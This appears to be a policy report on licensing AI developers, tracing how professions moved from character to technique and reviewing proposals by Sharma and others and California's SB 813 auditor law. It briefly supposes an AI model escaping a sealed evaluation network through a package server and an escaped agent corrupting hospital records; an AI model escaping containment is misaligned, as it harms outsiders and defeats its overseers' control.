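# What a professional licence for AI developers and deployers should rest on: character, technique or judgement

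## What a licence does and the three things it can rest on

Occupational licensing requires people to get official permission before doing a given kind of work. Doctors, lawyers, electricians and airline pilots need a licence in most countries. In the United States the share of jobs that require a licence rose from about 5 per cent in 1950 to about 22 per cent in the 2010s. The legal basis there dates from 1889, when the Supreme Court held in *Dent v. West Virginia* that a state may require physicians to hold a licence.

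Before a state grants a licence, someone has to decide that the applicant is fit for the work. That decision can rest on the applicant's character, tested technical competence, judgement in hard cases, or a mixture of these. Over time, the older professions have come to rely less on character and more on tested competence. People who build, deploy or audit powerful AI systems mostly work without a licence, since AI laws so far put most of their duties on firms. A state that wanted to license these people would have to decide what to base the licence on.

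### Licence, certification and registration

A licence is legal permission that a person or firm must have to do a given kind of work. Someone who treats patients without a medical licence, for example, breaks the law, however good the treatment. Certification is a body's statement that someone has met its standard, and others may still do the work without it. The economist Milton Friedman (1962) noted in *Capitalism and Freedom* that in most American states at the time, anybody could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could put CPA, for certified public accountant, after their names. Registration is entry on an official list, with or without a test of fitness, and often brings disclosure duties and a route for complaints. Friedman's example was the taxi driver, whose number hangs in the cab so that a passenger who comes to harm can identify the driver.

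The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for American state governments, sorts occupational regulation by whether the law reserves the title and whether it reserves the work. A licence reserves both, while certification reserves only the title. Registration, which the guide defines narrowly, requires people to give the state their name, address and services before they start, but it reserves no title and requires no proof of training.

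A credential's everyday name is a poor guide to whether it is a licence. A "certified nurse aide" in an American nursing home cannot legally do the job without the certificate, so the National Governors Association counts it as a licence. A certificate can also become a licence over time. Friedman noticed that many states were reserving more and more tasks for certified accountants, which made the certificate a licence for those tasks. A voluntary certificate in AI safety would also become a licence if a law barred people without it from signing off a model's release.

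Either a named person or a firm can hold a licence, and one held by a firm is called an entity licence. Part of the debate about AI is whether it is better to license firms than individuals. Banking regulators in many countries use both approaches. The bank needs its own permission to trade, and its senior managers must pass a fit and proper test, in which the regulator checks their honesty, competence and record before they take a sensitive post.

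### Entry, renewal and removal

A licensing authority can judge a person at entry, at renewal, and when someone proposes revoking the licence. The Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, uses a distinction from Wolfson and colleagues (1980) between regulating inputs, which keeps people out of an occupation, and regulating outputs, which forces them out. Under pure output regulation, anyone may start work, and an authority monitors performance and removes those who fall short.

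The regulator knows least about applicants at entry, when it has to guess from examination marks, references and their past record how they will behave in a job they have not yet done. The predictive validity of an entry score or check is how well it forecasts later performance or misconduct. Many professions improve the guess with supervised practice, a period of real work under a licensed person who decides when the newcomer may act alone.

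Licensing bodies require renewal because a licence holder's fitness to practise can decline over time. American teachers, for instance, must renew their certificates to keep teaching. In a 1963 article on uncertainty in medical care, the economist Kenneth Arrow credited a colleague with the point that entry requirements guarantee training but not good performance once medical technology has changed.

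The regulator has the best evidence when deciding whether to remove a licence, because it can compare what the practitioner did with the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law requires of a competent practitioner. But that evidence comes after the harm, and the threat of removal deters only people who would lose something by it. A surgeon who loses a licence loses a career, while a machine-learning engineer barred from approving model releases could probably find well-paid software work within weeks, so the threat would do little to deter the engineer unless the regime added fines or some other penalty.

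### Why states license

The usual argument for licensing starts from clients' lack of information. A patient cannot test an operation before having it. Arrow observed that most people are severely ill too rarely to learn from experience, and that physicians know far more than patients about what a treatment is likely to do. Patients therefore cannot fully enforce good care, so they rely on a general belief in the physician's ability, which strict entry requirements exist to support. An acting chairman of the FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, made licensing reform a signature initiative but still accepted that licensing can help where consumers lack the information to judge a provider, with health care as the classic example. Bad work can also harm people who never chose the practitioner, as in Friedman's example of an incompetent physician who sets off an epidemic by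 mistreating one patient.

The information gap alone makes a rather weak case for a licence. Friedman argued that if customers are ignorant, it is enough to inform them by certifying the good practitioners, and to let people who still prefer someone else take the consequences. Michael Metzger reached a compatible result with a formal model in a working paper for the FTC. Markets in which buyers cannot see quality do tend to become "lemons markets", where poor sellers drag down good ones. But a minimum standard may or may not leave society better off, so a lemons market cannot by itself justify licensing.

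The epidemic is harder to answer with certification, because the people who catch the disease never had a certificate to consult. Friedman granted that this argument had some appeal, but concluded that he could hardly see any case for licensing over certification. His reasoning deals only with the customer's ignorance. This gap matters a good deal for AI. A company that buys an AI system can ask for a certificate, but a hospital whose records an escaped AI agent has corrupted had no part in the purchase. The argument for requiring a licence rather than a certificate therefore has to rest mainly on harm to such third parties.

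### Character, technique and judgement

Character means a person's lasting dispositions, such as honesty and courage, which others infer mostly from past conduct. Technique is knowledge and skill that people can write down, teach and test against known right answers. Judgement is the ability to decide well where rules and known methods do not determine the answer. Haupt (2019), in a *Vanderbilt Law Review* article on professional licensing, discusses "Character and Fitness" and "Competence" under separate headings. In ordinary speech "competence" covers both technique and judgement, but for AI the two need separating because an examiner can mark technique, but not judgement, against an answer sheet.

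Arrow did not use the terms character, technique and judgement, but his account of the physician can include all three. The physician knows what treatments do, which is largely technique. The patient also relies on the physician to use that knowledge in the patient's interest, to advise further treatment without regard to the fee, and to certify illness truthfully even when a false certificate would please the customer. These are matters of character, which Arrow treated as part of what the physician sells, though the buyer cannot fully inspect it. Patients also give up much of their freedom of choice, for example over referral or hospitalisation, and they depend on the physician's judgement where medical knowledge does not settle the choice.

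A test can carry one of these labels but measure something else. Friedman quoted a Texas statute of 1952 that required every applicant for a pharmacist's licence to swear that he was not a Communist, which had no visible bearing on whether he would dispense honestly. A Maryland law, which the courts struck down, required trainee barbers to study the histology of the hair, skin, nails, muscles and nerves. That knowledge looks like technique but has little to do with cutting hair safely. We can likewise ask what any requirement in an AI licence has to do with the work.

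A person can have one of these qualities without another, as an invented example from bridge inspection shows. An inspector finds a crack in a girder, measures it correctly and leaves it out of her report because the county wants the bridge open for the summer. She has the technique but is dishonest, and more training would not have changed that. Her colleague honestly reports everything he sees, but he cannot read an ultrasonic trace, so he moves the probe over the crack without noticing it and files a report that is sincere but wrong.

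Suppose instead that the inspector finds the crack, sizes it properly and reports it in full. The crack is just inside the manual's limit, but the river has flooded twice since spring and shifted a pier, and the manual does not cover that combination. The inspector has the authority to close the bridge, restrict it or leave it alone. He leaves it open to lorries at full weight, although a weight limit for a fortnight would have caused little disruption. He is honest and skilled, but he has decided badly even if the bridge holds, because a judgement should be assessed by what the person knew, or could easily have found out, at the time.

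If the bridge falls, an investigator begins with much the same evidence in each version, a collapsed span and an inspection that did not lead to its closure. A licensing board has to learn what the inspector knew and believed to find out what went wrong and choose a remedy. The liar probably should not inspect bridges again, the colleague needs a course in ultrasonics, and the man who left the bridge open may need to work for a time under a more experienced inspector.

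Integrity is the part of character that keeps a person doing what they know to be right when they stand to lose by it. It overlaps with honesty but is not the same, since many people tell the truth only while it is easy. An inspector who knew that a bridge should close and kept quiet to save a contract failed in integrity. If she never saw the danger, she failed in technique or judgement, and urging her to be braver would not have helped. Integrity also supplies no knowledge, so a person who has a great deal of it but has misread the evidence will hold to the mistake under pressure. And because integrity shows only when a person has something to lose, a clean record from an easy career is weak evidence of it.

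### Whom an AI licence might cover

People who train models choose the data, the training method and the scale of the run. Those whose choices matter most work for a frontier developer, a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Other people must sign off on a training run, an evaluation or a public release before it can go ahead. People who oversee a deployed system watch it in use and can override it or switch it off. They usually work for a deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, such as a hospital that uses one to sort emergency patients. An AI auditor is an outside person or body that checks an AI system, or the controls around it, against a standard.

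Some of these jobs are better candidates for licensing than others. The state of Nebraska, which the National Governors Association cites, regards licensing as most appropriate when the work could do the public enough harm, when practitioners are highly independent and cannot be closely supervised, when the law can define the work clearly, and when the work does not consist mainly of things that anyone may ordinarily do. Auditors meet the independence test fairly well. Approving a release is easy to define because it comes down to a signature, but the person who signs works under a manager. Training is hard to define because a student who adjusts a small model on a laptop is doing the same kind of work as a frontier developer, on a vastly smaller scale. There are many overseers, and the harm they could prevent varies enormously with the system they oversee.

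A single licence for "AI professionals" would therefore fit badly. Arrow mentioned graded licensing, which lets a person do some medical tasks and not others, and the idea applies readily to AI roles. He also warned that grades may be much harder to enforce than an all-or-nothing rule.

### The approval case

In an example this report calls the approval case, an engineer at a frontier developer must decide whether to approve an evaluation run, a test of what a new model can do, on the day before the model's launch. The run will set the model hacking tasks inside a sealed group of computers. The firm's procedure requires seven isolation checks to confirm that nothing inside the group can reach the internet. Six have passed. The seventh, on a server from which the model can download software packages, needs another nine hours, which would delay the evaluation until after the launch. The engineer's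 manager says that the same set-up passed last month, that the launch date is public and that he wants her approval within the hour. The procedure allows her to waive a check if she records a reason.

A board that licensed on character would care whether she would plainly record the seventh check as unfinished in the log when her manager would prefer something vaguer. It would also care about her integrity, which here means whether she would still say that the run should wait, if she had concluded that, with him standing at her desk. The board cannot watch her in that hour, so it would have to look at her past conduct, including whether she has ever signed for a test she had not seen, whether she has reported her own mistakes, and what happened the last time she refused someone senior.

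If the licence rested on technique, the board would test whether she understands the seventh check. It would ask her how a package server can become a way out of a sealed network, which routes the partial results have already ruled out, and whether last month's pass still holds after the changes her colleagues have made since. Specialists could write down the right answers, and an examiner could mark hers against them.

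Deciding on the waiver requires judgement. She could approve the run, refuse it, disconnect the package server and give up some of the tasks, or take the matter to someone above her manager. The procedure permits all of these, and there is no accepted formula for weighing nine hours of delay against a small and poorly understood chance that the model gets out. A board that licensed on judgement would look at whether she notices that disconnecting the server might sacrifice little, how much weight she gives a public launch date, and whether she asks how bad each mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it. It could test her on invented cases, or read her supervisor's notes from her period of supervised practice.

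The board would learn little from her decision alone. She might refuse because she has seen a real danger, or because she does not understand the check and fears blame, and the log could look the same in both cases.

Small changes to the case would also change which quality it requires. If the procedure allowed no waiver, she would know what to do and would need only the character to do it under pressure. If researchers had a proven method for estimating the risk of escape from six passed checks and a partial seventh, much of what now takes judgement would become technique. How much a licence needs to test for judgement therefore depends partly on how firms write their procedures and how settled the field's methods are.

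## How professions moved from character to technique

In the early nineteenth century, British and American clients who could not judge a doctor's or lawyer's work relied largely on what sort of man he was. A century later they could rely on a diploma, an examination and an entry on an official register. In an influential account of this change, the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions had once justified their standing by their members' social origins and character, but later by scientific technique and efficient service (*The System of Professions*, 1988, "New Forms of Legitimacy"). Legitimacy here means outsiders' acceptance that a profession should have the work it has. Historians disagree about the reasons for the change because a profession can have legitimacy without doing the work well.

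### What clients once trusted

People who turned to the oldest professions had a great deal to lose: their lives in medicine, their liberty and fortune in law, and their souls in the ministry. The sociologist Steven Brint writes in *Professional Responsibility in an Age of Experts and Large Organizations* that these professions recruited mostly from the sons of gentry and merchants, and that in medicine and law the client's fee bought a counsellor's personal commitment as well as his learning. Social origin and character were hard to tell apart, and a patient who knew a physician's family probably thought he also knew how the physician would behave.

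*Physicians, Science, and Status* (Shortt, 1983) reports that Victorians tied professional status closely to character, and that the word covered initiative, self-reliance and usefulness. Some of these qualities are closer to energy than to virtue, so a modern licensing board might read a glowing Victorian testimonial and still not know whether the man was honest.

Science worked much the same way before it became a paid career. Steven Shapin explains in *The Image of the Man of Science* that eighteenth-century investigators of nature drew their standing from other roles, such as priest, physician or gentleman. The Paris Academy of Sciences commemorated dead members with tributes that praised their indifference to money and applause. These tributes are better evidence of what people expected of a man of science than of how such men behaved.

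Some institutions required both character and learning from the start. Andover Theological Seminary in Massachusetts, which opened in 1808, was the nation's first professional school, according to Light's *The Development of Professional Schools in America* (1982). Applicants needed a college education or its equivalent, evidence of piety, moral character and membership of a congregation. By 1836 Andover had admitted 693 students, of whom only 42 lacked a degree.

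### Examinations, registers and licences

Britain introduced entry examinations piecemeal. The Apothecaries Act of 1815 required new apothecaries, who did much of the country's general practice, to pass one. Solicitors had to pass one from 1836, and barristers from 1872. In 1854 Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan recommended that competitive written examinations replace patronage in the civil service. Commissioners began examining candidates the next year, and in 1870 the government opened most departments to competition. Many early professional examinations were oral, and written papers gradually replaced them. With written papers, every candidate answered the same questions, and examiners could mark the answers without knowing which family a candidate came from.

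The Medical Act of 1858 created the General Medical Council, which Shortt describes as giving Britain a national way to tell qualified practitioners from unqualified ones. Unqualified people could still treat patients as long as they did not pose as registered doctors, so the system was closer to certification than to licensing.

Training also changed. Apprenticeship was once the most common route into medicine, but it gradually disappeared in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and university education became the norm, according to the Open University's *Health, disease and society*. A master who has worked beside an apprentice for five years has a fair idea whether the apprentice lies, which is hard for an examiner to judge from written answers alone. Professions that moved their training into lecture halls therefore lost some of their best evidence of character, even if they still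 valued character.

American states had looser controls. The country had four medical colleges in 1800 and gained another 73 by 1877, of very uneven quality. Shortt calls licensing requirements chaotic until after 1870. Under a West Virginia law of 1882, a doctor had to either hold a diploma from a reputable medical college, have practised in the state for ten years, or pass an examination by the state board of health. Frank Dent had practised for about six years and held a diploma from a Cincinnati college of "eclectic" medicine, a movement that favoured botanical remedies. The board refused to accept the college as reputable. A state court fined Dent for practising unlawfully, and he took his case to the Supreme Court.

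The justices unanimously upheld the conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Justice Stephen Field rested the decision on patients' inability to judge a physician's skill, but he also held that a state may demand only qualifications that suit the profession and that applicants can attain by reasonable study or application. This limit favoured technique over social origin, because study cannot change an applicant's family. It gave less protection against rivals who controlled the test, because the board that decided which colleges were reputable also decided which school of medicine counted as knowledge.

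Abraham Flexner, a former schoolmaster with no medical training, visited the 155 medical schools of the United States and Canada for the Carnegie Foundation and published his report in 1910. He compared their entry requirements, teaching staff, finances, laboratories and access to hospitals, using Johns Hopkins University as his model, and recommended cutting the number of schools to 31. About 85 American schools remained in 1920. Flexner's share in the decline is hard to determine because the American Medical Association had been pressing weak schools for several years and closures had already begun. The reforms returned much of the responsibility for checking technique from state examiners to the schools. A licensing board could now presume that a graduate of an approved school had spent years in laboratories and on wards.

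### Why outsiders accepted technique

Abbott's explanation starts from professions' competition for jurisdiction, meaning exclusive control over a kind of work. To get it, they have to persuade legislators, employers and the public. *The professions as an object of study*, an essay on his work, quotes his observation that any occupation can obtain a licence, as beauticians have, or develop a code of ethics, as estate agents have. Abstract knowledge is what lets a profession defend its work and claim more of it, as medicine has done with alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (2021), a thesis on publishing in American computing, quotes Abbott on how academics justify professional work in terms of "larger values" by demonstrating its rigour and scientific logic. As those values shifted towards science and efficiency, fewer people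 respected a profession for its members' breeding.

If Abbott is right, technique can gain acceptance before it helps clients much. Medicine seems to support this. Shortt disputes the older account that science made doctors competent and competence brought them status. Between 1879 and 1884 researchers identified the organisms that cause leprosy, typhoid, malaria, tuberculosis, diphtheria, cholera and tetanus, but they did not yet have cures. The physiologists Michael Foster and Claude Bernard thought that practitioners had gained little from medical science. By then doctors already had schools, societies, journals and licensing standards.

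The older account is more accurate for surgery. William Rothstein, whose history of American physicians Shortt discusses, found only three forms of treatment in 1800 that worked well with few side effects: some surgical procedures, cinchona bark against malaria, and smallpox vaccination. Ether anaesthesia arrived in 1846 and antisepsis after 1867, and both gave patients good reason to trust a trained surgeon. Rothstein also noticed that malpractice suits had risen steeply by the end of the century. Courts need an agreed method to judge a doctor against, so the growth of technique gave the law a firmer standard of care.

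The historian Theodore Porter offered a rival explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that experts adopt explicit rules and calculations when outsiders distrust them, while those with secure standing prefer to keep their discretion. The rules protect experts from charges of favouritism, because anyone can check whether they were followed, but they need not produce better answers.

The British actuaries Porter describes resisted the shift from character to technique. Actuaries work out whether an insurer has enough money to meet its future claims. In 1853 a select committee of the House of Commons, worried about unsound life-insurance companies, looked for a uniform method that would let the public see which companies were solvent. The actuaries who gave evidence replied that no fixed method would do. Solvency depends on how long policyholders will live, what interest the company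 will earn and how much it will spend, and the right assumptions differ from one company to the next. They said the public had to rely on the judgement of a skilled and trustworthy actuary.

A simple calculation supports their argument. Suppose a company must pay out £100,000 in thirty years. If its investments earn 3 per cent a year, it needs about £41,200 today, which is £100,000 divided by 1.03 to the power of 30. If they earn 4 per cent, it needs about £30,800. Raising the assumed return by one percentage point cuts the sum by about a quarter, so any single rate that Parliament fixed would have misstated some companies' position. But a dishonest actuary could use the freedom to choose a rate to hide a shortfall, and an outsider who saw only the final figure could not have told him from an honest one.

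After the Albert Life Assurance Company collapsed in 1869, an Act of 1870 required insurers to publish their accounts and the basis of their valuations. Actuaries still chose the assumptions, but outsiders could now see them.

In the 1930s and 1940s, rival agencies, railways and power companies challenged the dams and flood defences planned by the United States Army Corps of Engineers. In response, the Corps turned cost-benefit analysis into an increasingly strict procedure. French state engineers, who belonged to an elite corps with far more prestige, had made similar calculations with much more latitude.

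A general change in values cannot explain why the actuaries defended their discretion within a year of the report that recommended examinations for the civil service, since both groups of experts lived in the same culture. Porter's theory can, but it needs an independent measure of security, because otherwise a historian can always call a profession secure if it resisted rules and insecure if it gave way. The actuaries' case also shows that a profession can accept tests of technique at entry while rejecting fixed rules for the work itself. Their own institute was already examining candidates by the early 1850s.

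Other sociologists have looked at who gained. Magali Sarfatti Larson (2018), reflecting on her earlier research, describes professionalisation as a project that linked relatively high levels of formal education to relatively desirable jobs. Light argues that an elite used the impartial language of science and the university to preserve its class position, a process he calls status transfer. Social origin was no longer a requirement, but Andover's students needed a degree, spare money and free time, and few families outside the elite could provide all of these. Flexner's standards also excluded people. He recommended keeping only two of the seven medical schools for Black students, and the other five closed.

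Technique did not always win trust. American seminaries became less religious as they modelled themselves on research universities, and in 1893 a spokesman for the seminary in Hartford, Connecticut, said that it existed to train ministers intellectually, not spiritually. Seminary graduates knew more theology than self-taught preachers, but Light notes that they could not show that this knowledge helped them meet parishioners' spiritual needs. The self-taught often preached as well or better, and the ministry declined as a profession. One likely reason is that a congregation can judge a sermon for itself. If so, a technical credential is worth most to a profession whose clients cannot assess the work.

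### From trustees to experts

Professions also changed what they promised society as a whole, though this happened later. In the nineteenth century large organisations began to employ engineers, accountants and social workers on salaries, and these employees often had no clients of their own whose trust they had to keep. Brint's *In an Age of Experts* (1994) describes how intellectuals and professional leaders extended the older idea of trust to them, and calls the result "social trustee" professionalism. On this view, a profession existed to serve health, justice or knowledge, and its members earned respect by putting that purpose above profit. The idea suited schoolteachers and social workers particularly well, because they could claim moral standing while their technical knowledge was still in doubt.

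To trace the idea's rise and fall, Brint and Charles Levy coded speeches given between 1875 and 1995 by leaders of ten professional associations and presidents of four colleges and universities. Until the Great Depression, association leaders appealed most often to their profession's service to civilisation, and much less often to its technical achievements. By 1970–1995, social and cultural themes made up only about a quarter of the total. The chemists and mechanical engineers were exceptions, since their presidents had talked mostly about technical achievements from the beginning.

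Brint dates the heyday of the trustee idea to 1880–1930 and its decline to the 1960s. Engineers, accountants and investment bankers saw nothing wrong with business and did not need an ideal that set them apart from it. States and corporations began to regulate more of professional work, often on the consumer's side, which made it harder for professionals to pose as the client's protector. The trustee gave way to the "expert" professional, who claimed specialised skill from advanced training and used it to advance an employer or a career. Brint's model of the expert is Robert McNamara, who brought detailed financial controls to the Ford Motor Company before he became Secretary of Defense.

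The speeches are better evidence for the trustee's decline than for the expert's rise, because much of what replaced the talk of civilisation was association business, such as membership and task forces. Brint's experts had given up the language of public service, but they still had discretion and worked in areas that called for judgement.

### What became of character

The dates alone make it unlikely that technique simply replaced character. If it had, the moral language should have faded as examinations spread, but *Dent* and the Flexner report both fall within the decades when professional leaders talked most about serving civilisation.

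Some reformers believed that an examination tested both character and technique. Thomas Macaulay's committee on the Indian Civil Service argued in 1854 that an intellectual test was also the best available moral test, because a young man who excels at his studies has probably been industrious and self-denying. Ellis (2014), in *Knowledge, character and professionalisation in nineteenth-century British science*, finds a related belief among men of science. They thought that independence, rationality and self-control mattered as much as knowledge in a professional scientist, and that a thorough scientific education developed those qualities. Macaulay's inference is rather weak, because although years of hard study are some evidence of diligence, a diligent person can still falsify a report.

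Governments checked character directly rather than inferring it. The order that set up the Civil Service Commission in 1855 required the commissioners to be satisfied with a candidate's character as well as his age, health and knowledge. The Medical Act of 1858 let the General Medical Council strike off a doctor for a felony or for "infamous conduct in any professional respect". In the 1890s New York barred convicted felons from practising medicine, and Benjamin Hawker, who had been convicted years earlier of performing an abortion, challenged the law. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Hawker v. New York* (1898), nine years after *Dent*. The majority held that character is as important a qualification as knowledge, and that a state may treat a past conviction as proof of bad character. In the following decades, American bar authorities set up their own character committees.

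Unlike the old testimonials from people who knew the applicant, many of these checks looked for disqualifying facts, such as a conviction, that a clerk could verify from a document. Character checks had taken on some features of an examination, with a written criterion and the same question for everyone. Porter's theory would predict this, since a board can defend a refusal based on a criminal record far more easily than one based on an impression. The drawback was a narrower check, since a clean record is weak evidence of integrity.

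In *The Scientific Life* (2008), Shapin argued that personal virtue is still a basis for trust in modern science. Many twentieth-century commentators had held that scientists are morally no better than other people, and that method and institutions keep science reliable. Shapin found that people in industrial laboratories, and the venture capitalists who fund new technology companies, relied heavily on personal acquaintance and on their sense of an individual's integrity and commitment. He attributed this to uncertainty, since investors can't test whether an unproven technology will succeed in ten years and so consider whether the person proposing it deserves trust.

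Shapin's evidence comes from funding and collaboration, where people choose their partners, so it applies only partly to licensing. An investor can spread money over twenty ventures and needs no reason to turn one down, but a licensing board has to apply one standard to strangers and defend its refusals in court. His work gives good reason to think that insiders still find character informative, though a board may have no fair way to learn what they know.

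On balance, the professions added technique to character. Technique became the main thing they offered the public and the main thing applicants spent years learning. Character remained a separate, narrower condition of entry and a ground for removal. Technique did replace some things outright, including family background as an acknowledged qualification and, at Hartford, spiritual training. No examination of judgement became as widely accepted as those for technique. Professions left much of judgement to supervised practice, the successor to apprenticeship, such as the hospital residency and the barrister's pupillage.

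## What AI laws and proposals now ask of people

No country or state appears to license individual AI developers as of October 2026. An engineer can train a frontier model, or approve its release, without a public authority first checking her character, technique or judgement. This conclusion is based on English-language sources from the United States, Britain, Ireland and the European Union, so there may be licensing rules elsewhere that it does not cover. The nearest thing to a licence is a Californian register that will cover AI auditors from 2029.

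Several authors have proposed licences for people who build AI, and others want to license its users. Legislatures have mostly written rules for people who check or oversee AI systems rather than for those who build them.

### Sharma's licensed AI engineer

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the fullest proposal in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She traces harmful AI to engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of tools to diagnose patients and predict the spread of the disease, and built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks. One review she cites found that none of 62 models was fit for clinical use, and another found that only five of 731 predicted adequately. Sharma sees two separate failures. Developers used bad data and weak methods, a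 failure of technique, and they also chose to sell half-finished products to desperate hospitals.

Under Sharma's scheme, universities would add compulsory courses on safety, security and ethics to AI degrees, very few of which require them now. Congress would create a federal licensing board of practitioners and lay members, which would first decide what work counts as AI engineering. The board and professional associations would then write technical and ethical standards. Sharma wants these to be far more detailed than existing codes. Her model is American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing drafts in the field and inviting public scrutiny. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. The board could then fine the engineer, require further training, restrict their work, or suspend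 or revoke their licence.

At entry, this licence would rest mainly on technique. A degree and an assessment of skill show what applicants know. Ethics courses also show only what applicants know, because a student can write a good essay on honesty and later sign off a system she knows to be unsafe. Two years earlier, Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, had left the board to decide whether applicants need a particular degree, an examination or some years of work experience, and whether a licence should ever expire. Of these requirements, the board could learn much about judgement only from work experience, and only if someone senior had watched the applicant and reported on her.

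Sharma expects character to develop within the profession and proposes no check on an applicant's honesty or past conduct. She thinks shared standards would turn many engineers' existing wish to do good into a culture of social responsibility, and the risk of losing their livelihood would restrain the others. This is close to the trustee ideal that Brint saw declining in the 1960s. Her evidence that this approach can work for AI consists of examples from other professions, such as the American Medical Association's rule against assisting in torture. Such rules show what a profession's leaders will declare in public, but they are weaker evidence of how its members behave under pressure.

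Judgement matters in Sharma's scheme mostly after something has gone wrong. Courts would hold licensed engineers to the practice their profession accepts, so experts in the field would testify on whether a decision was reasonable, and jurors could not substitute their own view. Sharma points out that most decisions at the cutting edge have more than one right answer. An engineer who held a minority view would not be committing malpractice as long as responsible authorities supported that view. The rule is lenient for a young field, though, because a careless custom would protect everyone who followed it.

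Sharma also wants one person to be responsible for each approval. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistakes. The professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for every part of the structure. Sharma would similarly make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. No one person can check all the work behind a large model, so the person who signs would need good judgement about whose work to trust.

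The scope of the licence is less settled. Sharma would exempt academic researchers and open-source contributors, arguing that they do not offer a service to the public, just as a physician doing laboratory research is not practising medicine. She would count training a model as AI engineering, but leaves open whether to count compiling the data or testing the model. The engineer in the approval case might therefore need no licence, because she is approving a test inside the firm. Yet a model that escaped during that test could damage outsiders' computers before the firm had sold anything.

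Sharma accepts that boards run by practitioners can keep out competitors and go easy on colleagues. Her remedies include more money for investigations, open disciplinary proceedings and equal numbers of practising and non-practising board members. A separate agency such as the FTC could enforce the standards.

### Regulation by function, signature or use

Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, a former solicitor who works on AI policy, proposed a British scheme in the Law Gazette in late 2023. Because AI developers come from many academic backgrounds and hold many job titles, Turner and Goodman would regulate people by what they do, as Britain already does in financial services. They define an AI professional as "an individual who develops AI systems in the course of business". That covers anyone paid for the work, including salaried employees of non-profit companies.

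This definition would be easier to apply than one a board has yet to write. It leaves out students and unpaid open-source volunteers, and it probably includes salaried researchers whom Sharma would exempt. But whether someone is paid is a poor guide to how dangerous their work is. A junior programmer who adjusts a shop's recommendation system would fall under the same regulator as someone who trains a frontier model, while a volunteer who released a dangerous tool would not.

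Turner and Goodman describe professional regulation as compulsory training and certification, followed by continuing requirements throughout a career. The entry test would therefore assess technique. They hope a code would also instil shared values of safety, security and trustworthiness, and they observe that even the most junior lawyer learns to question a superior when something seems wrong. Like Sharma, they treat integrity as something a profession teaches its members. Their article proposes no "fit and proper" test for AI developers, although British financial regulation, which they use as their model, has one for senior posts.

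A smaller profession might be enough. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, suggested creating the role of "AI architect", who would certify a system much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure. A company would need the architect's certificate to put a "Trustworthy AI" stamp on its product. A regulator would accredit architects, and those who failed in their professional duties could face disciplinary or court action.

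Accreditation would be a form of certification if companies could still sell unstamped systems, and a licence if a law required the stamp.

The proposal relies on personal accountability but doesn't specify what architects must know or how a regulator would assess them. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines acknowledge that people disagree about which standards, and whose ethics, make an AI system trustworthy. Until people agree, an architect would need a great deal of judgement to decide whether to sign.

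One proposal, an "AI driver's licence", would apply to users instead of builders. Everyone who uses an advanced AI system would have to take a course of perhaps five to twelve hours and pass an examination on safe and ethical use. An international standards body would set the requirements, and independent organisations would issue the licences. Companies offering advanced systems would have to check that each customer held one. A single licence would cover every such system, probably for life.

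This licence would rest on a modest amount of technique. The proposers considered background checks like those for gun owners but decided against them for now, because checks would add cost and delay and make the scheme less acceptable to the public. That is an odd choice for a scheme meant partly to prevent malicious use, since a fraudster can pass an examination on responsible use as easily as anyone else. The course would do more to prevent accidents, such as an employee trusting a system with a task it does badly. But the proposers expect the cheapest and most convenient licences to win the most customers, which would give issuers a reason to make the examination easy and could reduce even that benefit.

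### California's rules for AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organisation", or IVO, for AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing risk. Under the final text, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the state's Government Operations Agency chooses these organisations. Some summaries, including the one that opens GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), still describe a state commission that would choose them, but the legislature removed the commission in August.

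The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write most of the rules. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. In setting its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an organisation can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, whether it employs or engages people with enough technical expertise, and how it manages conflicts of interest. It must also consider whether the organisation is free from the control of the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result.

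The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that reasonably calls an organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. The statute sets no fixed term for a designation and no process for appealing its loss. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence.

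This is certification of organisations. An AI auditor can work without the designation, and under the statute no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI. No named employee has to pass a test, because the organisation as a whole must have the expertise.

SB 813's independence rules reduce an auditor's reasons to be dishonest, but they do not show whether the auditor is honest. A ban on payment by results, for example, removes one such reason and has the practical advantage that an official can check it by reading a contract. The statute comes closest to judging character when it lets the agency consider doubtful conduct as a ground for removing an organisation, but by then the organisation may have assessed many systems.

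The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group known as BSA, complained in a letter of 25 August that the bill set "few objective minimum qualifications". BSA was right that the bill did not require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or independent validation of their methods. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists one more amendment on the day after the letter, but the enacted statute contains none of these four requirements either. BSA opposed the whole bill and has an interest in the outcome, since its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose systems an IVO might assess.

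BSA also argued that AI auditing is too immature for state designation, because methods vary with the system, the risk and the purpose of the assessment. That is a reason to wait, but it also makes the missing qualifications harder to write. An experience requirement depends on some agreement about which experience counts, and in a new field it could favour the few firms that started first. The agency may still add firmer requirements when it writes its criteria.

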